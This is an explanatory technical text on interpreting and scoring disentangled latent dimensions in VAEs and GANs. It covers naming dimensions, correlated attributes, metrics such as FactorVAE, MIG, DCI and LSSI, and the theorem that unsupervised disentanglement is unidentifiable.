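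Labelled attributes make naming more systematic. *EigenGAN* lists up to five CelebA labels for each dimension, choosing those that share the most information with it. Some dimensions matched no label. One of these clearly turned the head, but CelebA has no label for pose. Another dimension changed smiling, and it matched "high cheekbones", "mouth open" and "narrow eyes" because all three go with a smile. An automatic procedure that took only the best match could have named it after the cheekbones. Labels also carry their annotators' meaning, and Marconato and colleagues warn that a user may understand the same word differently.

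A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, can propose names for dimensions without labels or an expert. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (2024) describes a procedure that prompts GPT-4-vision to describe what changes across the images of a traversal. Such a model will usually produce a fluent answer even if the traversal shows nothing that a person could name. The procedure therefore samples several answers and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the dimension has no clear meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the meaning is clear, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

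*LatentExplainer* (2024) compares generated descriptions with reference descriptions for the dimensions of a β-TCVAE. Its method also tells the language model how the code was trained to behave. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the score for shared four-word phrases from 11.0 to 18.1 out of 100 on the computer-drawn rooms, and from 3.7 to 12.2 on dSprites. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, no score exceeded 3.2. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The score also depends on wording, so a correct description in different words scores low, while "the hue of the wall increases" shares most of its words with "the brightness of the wall increases" despite naming a different property. Asking the model to predict the codes of new images from its proposed name would be a more direct test.

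### One name for two properties

The CelebA dimension that ran from an elderly man to a younger woman shows how a name can pass several of these checks and still be wrong. An analyst who expected age would see the face grow younger in the traversal, and the dimension would probably correlate with the label "young". The name "gender" would pass the same two checks equally well, because the face also changes from a man's to a woman's.

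Part of the difficulty is that attributes are correlated in the data. According to the ratios in *Generative adversarial interpolative autoencoding* (2018), about 22% of the men and 89% of the women in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the collection, are labelled young. In a sample with as many men as women, a dimension that recorded only gender would correctly predict whether a face is labelled young about 84% of the time. The same imbalance affects methods that start from the label. To change an attribute, the researchers subtracted the average code of faces without it from the average code of faces with it, and added the difference to other codes. Adding the difference for "older" also made faces look more male.

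An analyst can test whether a dimension represents age, gender or both by comparing groups that differ in only one of them. Suppose the dimension has an average value of −1.2 for older men, −0.3 for young men, 0.2 for older women and 1.1 for young women. Age then changes the value by 0.9 within each gender, and gender changes it by 1.4 within each age group. So an accurate name must include both, such as "older and male to younger and female". If the analyst called it "age", someone checking whether gender had influenced a prediction would conclude that it had not.

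A compound name is accurate but still leaves the credit undivided. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) deals with a similar problem in a face generator, where age and gender had a correlation of 0.49 by one measure and 0.42 by another. The remedy is to define new directions in the code. If $a$ is the direction for age and $g$ the direction for gender, both of length 1, then

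$$a' = a - (a \cdot g)\,g$$

is a direction for age without its component along gender. Moving a code along $a'$ changed age and barely affected gender. The researchers added glasses to faces in the same way without making them older or more male. This works only if one already has a direction for gender, which usually means having labels for it.

### Interpretability as the transfer of names

Marconato and colleagues define interpretability in terms of naming. A person has concepts and words for them, and a machine has a learned representation. The two can communicate if the person's names can transfer to the machine's dimensions without changing meaning. In their thought experiment, the person has a knob for each property of a scene and a display of the machine's representation. If turning the brightness knob shows the person which dimension to call "brightness", the name has transferred.

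This is the reverse of a traversal, since the person changes the scene and looks at the code. One can redraw a computer-drawn shape to do this, but with photographs one has to use annotated images instead.

In the simplest case, each property can change without affecting the others. A learned dimension $M_j$ then has to take the form

$$M_j = f_j\left(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\right)$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the single factor assigned to the dimension, $N_j$ is random noise that is independent of everything else, and $f_j$ is a function. Marconato and colleagues call the representation aligned if it meets two conditions:

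- **One factor only.** As long as the assigned factor stays fixed, the dimension does not respond when someone forcibly changes the others.
- **Monotonic in expectation.** As the assigned factor increases, the average value of the dimension over the noise either always rises or always falls.

The word "forcibly" allows for factors that are correlated in the data, as in the earlier example of large shapes that are mostly red.

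"In expectation" allows for noise. Suppose that raising a shape's brightness from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the average code from −0.5 to −0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 around each average. In about one in six pairs of shapes with these brightnesses, the darker shape will have the higher code. The name still transfers because the averages are in the right order, but a person would need to see more than one pair to be confident.

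The monotonic condition excludes the scrambled scales that disentanglement permits. It also reduces the number of examples a person must annotate to name the dimensions. For ten yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that a user might have to annotate up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, examples to work out how an unaligned code relates to the concepts. With an aligned code, the number grows in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each concept once identifies its dimension. Several dimensions can follow the same factor, since the person can give them all the same name.

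Many concepts don't fit this simple case. The two beta-VAE dimensions that behaved like the sine and cosine of a shape's rotation each fail the monotonic condition, because sine and cosine both rise and fall as the angle increases. Marconato and colleagues therefore allow names to transfer to blocks of dimensions, so the pair can be named "rotation". Each block of dimensions must respond to only one block of factors, and within a block the mapping must be reversible on average and simple enough for a person to anticipate. A block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be hard to understand, even if the mapping were reversible. They leave it to user studies to determine what is simple enough, because there is no formula for it.

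Some concepts also cause changes in others. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a representation with separate dimensions for temperature and colour will show a change in both, even when both are named correctly. The proper check is to change the colour while holding the temperature fixed, for instance with paint, and see whether only the colour dimension responds.

Even then, the person may draw a wrong conclusion about the representation. If it contains no link between its dimensions for temperature and colour, raising the temperature will leave the colour unchanged, and a decoder would presumably draw hot metal that does not glow. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues also require that changing the person's concepts and changing the machine's dimensions lead to matching results. They note that no existing metric suits concepts that depend on each other, so the common separation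 scores are of little help here.

The account is a theory, and it is hard to apply in practice mainly because the annotations should come from the person who will read the explanations. Crowd workers lack the expertise for tasks such as diagnosis. Labels collected from online sources or language models may mix several people's meanings and omit important concepts. Marconato and colleagues propose training the model on generic labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the particular user. They accept that alignment may be approximate, much as people communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean.

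### Comparing human and network dimensions

One way to study the alignment between two sets of dimensions is to obtain both from the same task. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used an odd-one-out task in which the participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The human data were 4.7 million published judgements. For the network data, they took activations from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier introduced in 2014. They multiplied the activations of each pair of images number by number and added up the products. The pair with the largest total counted as the most similar, and the remaining image was the odd one out.

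They then gave every image a short list of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, and adjusted the numbers to predict the choices. They did this once for the people and once for the network, starting with 150 dimensions and removing those that were relevant to too few objects. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, classified each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear. They agreed on about 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater decided the rest.

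| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Odd-one-out choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Dimensions found | 68 | 70 |
| Variance in similarity captured | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Dimensions rated unclear | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Predominant kind | Semantic | Visual and mixed |

Like VGG-16, four other networks had a larger share of visual or mixed dimensions than people did, although this visual emphasis was weaker in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A network can therefore sort photographs into semantic classes even when its measure of their similarity depends largely on appearance. This matters for explanations because a dimension whose most typical images are all food may partly reflect a colour or texture common in pictures of food.

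Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the names given to the network's dimensions fitted, and by the usual standards the names were well supported. Twelve people had labelled each dimension after looking at 30 images, from the most typical to less typical ones. Heat maps highlighted parts of the images that fitted the labels. New images generated to maximise a dimension also fitted its labels. Changing the colour, shape or background of images mostly had the expected effect.

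The comparison with people was less favourable. Similarities between objects in the two sets had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, and the match declined steadily over the rest. The researchers then looked for images with a high value on a human dimension and a low value on its closest counterpart in the network, or the reverse. The human dimension for animals had consistently high values for animals, but the network's counterpart had very low values for some animals and high values for cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals. The network also had a dimension for string-like things that included other objects, possibly because they were thin and curved.

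The earlier checks missed this because most of them were searches for images that fitted the name. A dimension with high values for animals could represent "animal" or a broader property that many pictures of animals share. An analyst should therefore also look for images that fit the name but have low values, and for images that have high values but don't fit the name. The study is limited in that its human dimensions summarise many people's judgements in one task, so they may not match a particular user's vocabulary.

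*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that adding knowledge from human similarity judgements to networks made them more consistent with people and improved their performance on various other tasks. Such training might make names easier to transfer, but it changes the network, so it cannot fix the explanation of a classifier already in use.

### Signs of a wrong name

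A dimension's name becomes doubtful when traversing the dimension changes something else in other images. In de Mijolla and colleagues' code for handwritten digits, the dimension for writing style mixed 7s and 9s, so changing it may alter more than style. *EigenGAN* describes similar cases in two competing methods, where a dimension for smiling also changed the fringe and one for pose also changed the lighting. Such side effects are easy to miss by eye. If a detector for another property exists, running it on a few hundred traversals will show whether that property consistently changes with the named one.

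Rare combinations of features are a harder test of a dimension's name. If nearly all large shapes in the training data are red, a dimension called "size" should also be tested on large blue shapes and small red ones. For the CelebA dimension, the informative faces are those of young men and older women. Marconato and colleagues warn that a code can separate factors on its training data but mix them on unfamiliar inputs, such as an image with a shape near the edge when all the training images had it in the centre. After such a failure, the analyst can sometimes keep the name and record the range in which it holds. Marconato and colleagues argue that for a classifier of ripe apples, "colour" may only need to be reliable for the colours that occur in its explanations, such as red but not blue.

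Another warning sign is that the dimension disappears when the model is retrained from a different random start. Checking this requires matching dimensions between the two models, and with dozens of candidates some will match by chance. Mahner and colleagues, who repeated their procedure 32 times, avoided this problem by using half of the objects to find each dimension's best match in the other runs and the other half to measure how good the match was. A name that holds in only one run may still describe that run correctly, but the property it refers to is partly an accident of training.

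Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, went beyond repeated runs and compared 162 vision models, with 50 dimensions each. They scored every dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models and asked crowd workers to classify 1,059 representative ones. The workers rated 78% of the dimensions that recurred least as neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. A dimension found in only one model is therefore much less likely to have a meaning that people recognise, so a confident name for it deserves more suspicion.

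The researchers removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much less accurately the rest reproduced the model's similarities between images. This loss was almost unrelated to how widely the removed dimension recurred (a correlation of 0.08). Leaving out every dimension without a recognisable name could therefore hide a substantial part of what the model represents.

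## Scoring how well the dimensions are separated

Researchers compare many training runs using scores that reduce a whole code to one number. Most of these scores need data with known factors, such as dSprites or the plain shapes that vary in hue, brightness and size. The scores differ mainly in the faults they detect. A code can spread one factor over several dimensions, pack several factors into one dimension, or leave a factor out, and none of the common scores detects all three faults.

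### Guessing which factor stayed the same

The beta-VAE score, which produced the 99.23% for dSprites in 2017, comes from Higgins and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. Choose one factor at random, for example hue.
2. Generate pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same hue, while everything else varies at random.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their codes in each dimension.
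4. Average these differences over a batch of pairs.
5. After repeating this for many batches, train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor the pairs had in common. The score is its accuracy on new batches.

Suppose that hue, brightness and size each follow the standard bell curve and each have their own dimension. For pairs with the same hue, the average absolute differences are about (0, 1.13, 1.13), and the zero shows that hue is the shared factor. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because a more powerful one might separate the factors itself and so hide the fact that the learned dimensions separate them poorly.

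Kim and Mnih explain how a code that ignores a factor can still score 100%. If the code has dimensions for hue and brightness but none for size, the averages are (0, 1.13) when hue is the same, (1.13, 0) when brightness is the same and (1.13, 1.13) when size is the same. The classifier can therefore identify size by elimination. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) adds that the score depends on the choice of classifier and optimiser, and most of all on the number of pairs in a batch.

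Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score uses batches of images that share the same value of one factor. For each batch, it divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole data set, finds the dimension that varies least within the batch, and counts one vote linking that dimension to the shared factor. After many batches, it matches each dimension to the factor with which it has the most votes. The score is the share of new batches for which this rule names the right factor. The rule has no settings to tune. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses batches of 64 images, collects votes from 10,000 batches, and leaves out dimensions with a variance below 0.05 as unused.

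The code without size has a FactorVAE score of about 67%. When size is the same throughout a batch, neither dimension varies less than usual, so the votes for size are split between the two and never form a majority.

However, an entangled code can score 100% on both measures. For example, if hue and brightness are independent, a code could rotate their axes by 30 degrees, so that one dimension is 0.87 × hue + 0.5 × brightness and the other is 0.87 × brightness − 0.5 × hue. In a batch with constant hue, the first dimension keeps a quarter of its usual variance and the second keeps three quarters. The first therefore always varies least in such batches, and both scores reach 100%, even though changing a shape's hue changes both dimensions. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, built a more extreme case. Each of their three dimensions blended all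 three factors with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the FactorVAE score was still 100%.

### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues, who developed the β-TCVAE, proposed a score that needs no classifier. For each factor, it finds the two dimensions with the most information about that factor and measures the gap between them:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

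Here $v_k$ is one of the $K$ factors, $z_{j_k}$ is the dimension with the most information about it, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, or how uncertain its value is before we see the code. If hue has four equally common values, its entropy is 2 bits. If the best dimension gives 1.6 bits about hue and the next best gives 0.4, the gap is (1.6 − 0.4)/2, or 0.6.

The gap is small when a factor is spread over several dimensions. A code that records rotation as a sine and a cosine has a gap of zero for rotation, because both dimensions are equally informative about it. This score is harsh if an explanation can treat the two dimensions as one block.

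Packing several factors into one dimension does not lower the score. Suppose one dimension has 16 levels, one for each combination of four hues and four brightnesses, and a second dimension represents size. The first dimension contains all the information about hue and brightness, and the second contains none, so every gap is 1 and the code gets a perfect score.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on the order of a dimension's values. Scrambling the scale on which a dimension records hue leaves its gap unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that the dimension rises or falls steadily with its factor, which Marconato and colleagues require for naming.

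The result depends on how one estimates mutual information. *A Sober Look* takes the encoder's means and divides each dimension into 20 bins, whereas Chen and colleagues use codes with the encoder's noise added, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The SAP score of Kumar and colleagues also measures the gap between the two best dimensions for a factor, but it compares how accurately a linear model can predict the factor from each one. The score therefore depends on how the dimensions are scaled. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested a code that stored the fifteenth power of each of two factors in a separate dimension. Each dimension always increased with its factor, yet the SAP score was only 0.32.

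### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In 2018 Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed scoring these faults separately. Their method, called DCI, first trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code. It then measures how important each dimension was for each prediction, using, for example, the weights of a linear model or the splits in a set of decision trees.

**Disentanglement** measures how far a dimension serves a single factor. If $P_{ik}$ is the share of dimension $i$'s importance that goes to factor $k$, its score is

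$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}$$

which is one minus the entropy of the shares, scaled so that an even division among all $K$ factors gives 0. For three dimensions of equal overall importance, the calculation might look like this:

| | Hue | Brightness | Size | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
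| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | |

For dimension 1, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.30, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.70. The mean score over the three dimensions is 0.69. When dimensions differ in overall importance, the mean weights each score by that dimension's importance.

**Completeness** measures how far a factor depends on a single dimension, using the same calculation on the columns. Hue has importances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, or shares of 0.64, 0.36 and 0, so its completeness is 0.41. The mean over the three factors is 0.67.

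**Informativeness** is the error in predicting the factors from the code. It is needed because a code can be neatly arranged and still contain too little information to recover the factors.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues illustrate the difference between disentanglement and completeness with rectangles of length $x$ and width $y$. In the code $(x, x^2, y, y^3)$, every dimension depends on one factor, so disentanglement is high. Completeness is low if the prediction model uses both dimensions for each factor. A code with only one dimension has high completeness, because no factor can be spread across several dimensions, but low disentanglement if that dimension mixes length and width.

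They also found cases where the disentanglement score is misleading. With eleven factors and eleven dimensions, suppose each dimension has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. The code scores only 0.60 because the many small shares add up to a large entropy, though most people would call it well separated. In another case, one dimension recorded its factor perfectly, while the second had almost no importance for any factor. The score was still 0.957 because the weighting nearly removed the second dimension from the mean. The informativeness score would show that the second factor was missing.

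### How far the scores agree

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares six scores on more than 12,000 trained models and seven sets of images. It uses rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the models. Five of the six scores agreed strongly on dSprites, a coloured version of it, and a version with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as the background. They agreed only mildly on the other four sets. The pairs that agreed most closely were the beta-VAE score with the FactorVAE score, and the mutual information gap with DCI disentanglement.

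The exception was Modularity, which Ridgeway and Mozer introduced in 2018. It takes a dimension's mutual information with every factor and subtracts a penalty for information about any factor but the main one:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*} m_k^2}{m_{k^*}^2\,(K-1)}$$

where $m_k$ is the information about factor $k$ and $k^*$ is the main factor. The study does not explain why Modularity stood apart, but the formula suggests a reason. A dimension with 1.5 bits about hue, 0.5 about brightness and none about size scores 0.94, because squaring makes the smaller number almost negligible. The DCI formula, applied to the same proportions, gives 0.49. Modularity also counts a dimension with a hundredth of a bit of information as heavily as one with two bits.

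It is surprising that the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement agree so well, since one detects spreading and the other detects packing. *A Sober Look* raises the possibility that in codes from variational autoencoders the two faults go together. Even so, individual models can differ sharply. The study shows a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I trained on computer-drawn rooms, whose traversals look about equally well separated, with the DIP-VAE-I perhaps slightly better:

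| Model | Mutual information gap | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE is twice as good as the DIP-VAE-I by the first score but worse by the second. This is probably because the DIP-VAE-I spread some factors over several dimensions, as Kumar and colleagues found it can when the code has more dimensions than it needs.

The choice of score therefore affects which model one ends up with. In *Challenging Common Assumptions*, training settings chosen with one score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the same score judged the result on the same data. When a different score was the judge, the figure fell to 62.6%. (Random starting points also had a large effect on all these scores.)

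All of these comparisons used independent, evenly distributed factors and mostly synthetic images. The scores can be harder to interpret when factors are correlated. For example, if most large shapes are red, a dimension that follows only size also carries information about hue, which narrows the mutual information gap for hue even though the code is disentangled.

### Scoring without the true factors

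Kim and Mnih (2018) called a reliable score for data without known factors an important direction for research. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed an algorithm for choosing settings such as $\beta$ without labels. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) replaced the unknown factors with the features of the input, such as pixels or the columns of a table. Its scores measure whether different dimensions correspond to different features.

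They developed the scores alongside a model called bfVAE, which minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta\left|D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - C\right| + \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

averaged over the data. This combines the target for the amount of information in AnnealedVAE with the total correlation penalty in FactorVAE. Setting $\gamma$ and $C$ to 0 gives the beta-VAE, and setting $\beta$ to 1 and $C$ to 0 gives FactorVAE.

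Lang and colleagues measure the link between a dimension and a feature in two ways. The traversal-based measure, FVH-LT, computes the variance of every output feature along a dimension's latent traversal. Averaging these variances over images gives a table with one row per dimension and one column per feature. A dimension for smiling should have large values for pixels around the mouth and small values elsewhere.

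The regression-based measure, DBSR-LS, predicts each dimension directly from the input features, without using the decoder. Its linear model sets most coefficients to zero. The model divides the coefficients into a part common to several dimensions and a part specific to each one, and only the specific part goes into the table. Because the model is linear, it can miss a dimension that depends nonlinearly on its features. DBSR-LS also required too much computation to run on CelebA or on a set of gene measurements with 20,264 features.

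Both measures average over several training runs, usually ten. But the order of the dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 1 in one run may correspond to dimension 3 in another. Lang and colleagues match them as follows:

1. In each run, divide the dimensions into informative and uninformative ones by their Kullback-Leibler terms.
2. Use the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference.
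3. Correlate the rows of each other run's table with the rows of the reference table.
4. Match the pair with the highest correlation, remove both, and repeat until no remaining pair exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5.

The procedure then randomly matches whatever is left. Because the final table is an average, it describes what a training method tends to produce. Someone who wants to explain a classifier with a particular encoder should also compute the table for that encoder alone.

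The latent space separation index, or LSSI, turns the table into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \left|A_{ki}-A_{ji}\right|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \left(A_{ki}+A_{ji}\right)}$$

$A_{ki}$ is the strength of the link between dimension $k$ and feature $i$, ignoring its sign. The fraction is 1 when no two dimensions share a feature and 0 when all dimensions have identical rows. The strong links are the largest entries in the table, and there are as many of them as there are features. The factor $c_1$ is the proportion of features with at least one strong link, and $c_2$ is low when one or a few dimensions have most of the strong links.

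For example, two dimensions might have the rows (4, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 4) across four features. The absolute differences between the rows add up to 12 and the entries add up to 16, so the fraction is 0.75. Every feature has a strong link and the two dimensions have equal shares, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1 and the index is 0.75.

This definition suits tables of measurements better than images. In data on white wines, one bfVAE dimension was linked to fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another to density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide. These are different columns, as the index requires. In images, hue and brightness change the same pixels. If changing brightness alters every pixel more than changing hue does, with rows such as (4, 4, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2), all the strong links belong to brightness. Then $c_2$ is 0 and so is the index, even if each dimension follows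 its own factor perfectly.

The published results fit this concern. On CelebA, bfVAE had dimensions that Lang and colleagues identify with sex, hair, skin tone and lighting, head direction and background, yet its index was only 0.116. That was the highest of six models, with FactorVAE next at 0.052. On handwritten digits, bfVAE reached 0.184 and no other model exceeded 0.095. Lang and colleagues attribute low values on real data to the data's complexity and to factors that affect overlapping features. They recommend using the index to compare models, because there are no reference ranges yet for a good value.

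To validate the index, they compared it with the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores on two synthetic tables with known factors. For the smaller one, with 15 columns and four factors, the results were:

| Model | LSSI, traversal | LSSI, regression | Beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.891 | 0.979 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.987 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.962 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
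| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.841 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.366 | 0.906 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

These numbers show a monotonic relationship between the index and the older scores only for the top two models, although Lang and colleagues describe the relationship as consistently monotonic. The beta-VAE has the lowest traversal-based index but the third-highest FactorVAE score, and DIP-VAE-I is third on the index but last on the beta-VAE score. In the larger table, the beta-VAE came last on every measure, but the other five models' older scores were all 0.99 or 1.00, which leaves little to compare.

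The regression-based index also doesn't show when a factor is missing, because it is computed without a list of factors. On the smaller table, FactorVAE had the highest index even though it found only three informative dimensions for the four factors.

The low values for the beta-VAE are also weak evidence about the method as normally used, because $\beta$ was 0.03 and 0.05 on the two synthetic tables, which makes the penalty weaker than in a plain variational autoencoder. Since bfVAE includes the beta-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases, it should at least match them with suitable settings. The comparison is better evidence that the extra flexibility can help than that the index measures disentanglement.

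### Choosing a score

For explaining predictions, the scores of individual dimensions and factors are more useful than the average. In the DCI example, the mean of 0.69 hides the fact that dimension 3 is safe to name and dimension 2 is not. The best choice of score depends on what one needs to know:

| Question | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does this dimension follow only one factor? | DCI disentanglement | Factors that the code leaves out |
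| Does this factor have one dimension to itself? | DCI completeness or the mutual information gap | Other factors in the same dimension |
| Can one recover the factor from the code at all? | DCI informativeness | Any kind of entanglement |
| Does holding a factor constant leave a recognisable trace in the code? | FactorVAE score | Codes with partly rotated axes |
| Do the dimensions affect different parts of the input, when the factors are unknown? | LSSI | Missing factors, and separate factors that change the same pixels |

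## Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee the dimensions

Two training runs with identical settings can differ in whether they give each factor its own dimension. This is partly because different sets of factors can produce exactly the same collection of images, and a method that receives only the images has no basis for choosing between those sets.

### A case to check by hand

Take the sum and difference of hue $h$ and brightness $b$ from the earlier example, where each property follows the standard bell curve independently of the other:

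$$u = \frac{h+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{h-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $u$ and $w$ have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $h$ minus half the variance of $b$, which is 0. Because $u$ and $w$ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so the pair $(u, w)$ has the same joint distribution as $(h, b)$.

One drawing program picks $h$ and $b$ at random and paints a shape with that hue and brightness. Another picks $u$ and $w$ at random, computes $h = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u-w)/\sqrt{2}$, and paints in the same way. The values $h = 1.2$ and $b = 0.2$ in the first program correspond to $u = 0.99$ and $w = 0.71$ in the second, and both programs paint the same shape. Each image is as likely under one program as under the other, so nobody could tell which program drew the images, even with an unlimited number of them.

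An encoder that returns $h$ and $b$ is disentangled if the true factors are $h$ and $b$, but entangled if they are $u$ and $w$, because raising $u$ alone changes both $h$ and $b$. People prefer hue and brightness because they have words for them, but that preference cannot be inferred from the pixels. If the encoder returned $u$ and $w$ instead, an explanation would attribute the effect of brightness to two dimensions.

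### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that the same ambiguity exists for independent factors of any continuous distribution. Let $z$ consist of two or more factors with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ from the possible factor values to themselves such that

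$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ almost everywhere}, \qquad P(f(z) \leq v) = P(z \leq v) \;\text{ for all } v.$$

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one factor changes every new coordinate, so the new coordinates are completely entangled with the old ones. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with zero probability. The condition on the probabilities means that the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

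The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is the proportion of images with a lower value. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The factors now form a round cloud.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. This leaves the distribution of the cloud unchanged but makes every new coordinate depend on every factor.
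4. Convert each coordinate back to a percentile, and then to the scale of the original factor.

Only the multiplication by $A$ mixes coordinates, since the other steps treat each one separately. A suitable matrix is $A = I - 2vv^T$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 whose first entry is $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and whose other entries are equal. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many solutions.

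Suppose hue and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees would be detectable, because its corners would stick out. The four steps avoid this. A shape with hue 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0. If step 3 uses the sum and difference from the earlier example, both values become 0.91, which corresponds to a percentile of 0.82. If brightness rises to 0.6 while hue stays the same, the new coordinates move from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.86, 0.77). Both coordinates change, yet across the whole collection the new coordinates still fill the square evenly. Positions in dSprites also fill a square, which might help to explain why beta-VAEs aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. This spread therefore rules out straight diagonal axes, but not bent ones like these.

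Specialists in independent component analysis already knew of a similar problem. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable, meaning that the data determine the sources up to order and scale. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the sources are not generally identifiable when the mixing is nonlinear, as it is when a program turns size and position into pixels. The newer theorem adds an explicit way to construct factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

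### What the theorem leaves open

By the theorem, no method that receives only images can recover the factors for every possible way of generating images from independent factors. If a method correctly returned $h$ and $b$ for one of the drawing programs above, it would receive the same input from the other program and incorrectly return $h$ and $b$ again.

A model can still find the true factors in particular cases, but it needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. These biases must lead the model to certain codes, and the data must be such that those codes match the true factors. In a neural network, a preference for simplicity does not separate the true factors from $u$ and $w$. A program that starts from $u$ and $w$ has an extra step, the rotation, but a decoder can include it in the weights of its first layer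 without becoming any larger.

The proof covers only independent factors, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't apply to methods that receive labels, pairs of related images or other extra information. It also doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces an entangled code.

### What happened in 12,000 training runs

To find out, the same study trained 12,600 models on seven data sets: dSprites, three variants of it, and images of cars, toys and computer-drawn rooms. It tested six methods (beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) at six regularisation strengths each (values of $\beta$ or its equivalent), and repeated every combination from 50 random starting points, or seeds, on each data set. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions, so the comparison isolates the effect of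 the training objective.

No method was consistently best. On the cars data set, the ranges of FactorVAE scores for the six methods overlapped heavily, and a run with a good random seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting. On average across data sets and scores, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in separation. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed.

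*Challenging Common Assumptions* concludes that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method. The percentages support this for seeds and settings combined, but regularisation strength alone added only 22 percentage points. The study also fixed the six strengths in advance, so a method might have done better with other values.

Large differences between runs would matter less if one could pick out the good runs without labels. The study tried four quantities that can be computed without them: the reconstruction error, the Kullback-Leibler term, the evidence lower bound and the estimated total correlation. Some correlated with the separation scores in some cases, but there was no consistent pattern.

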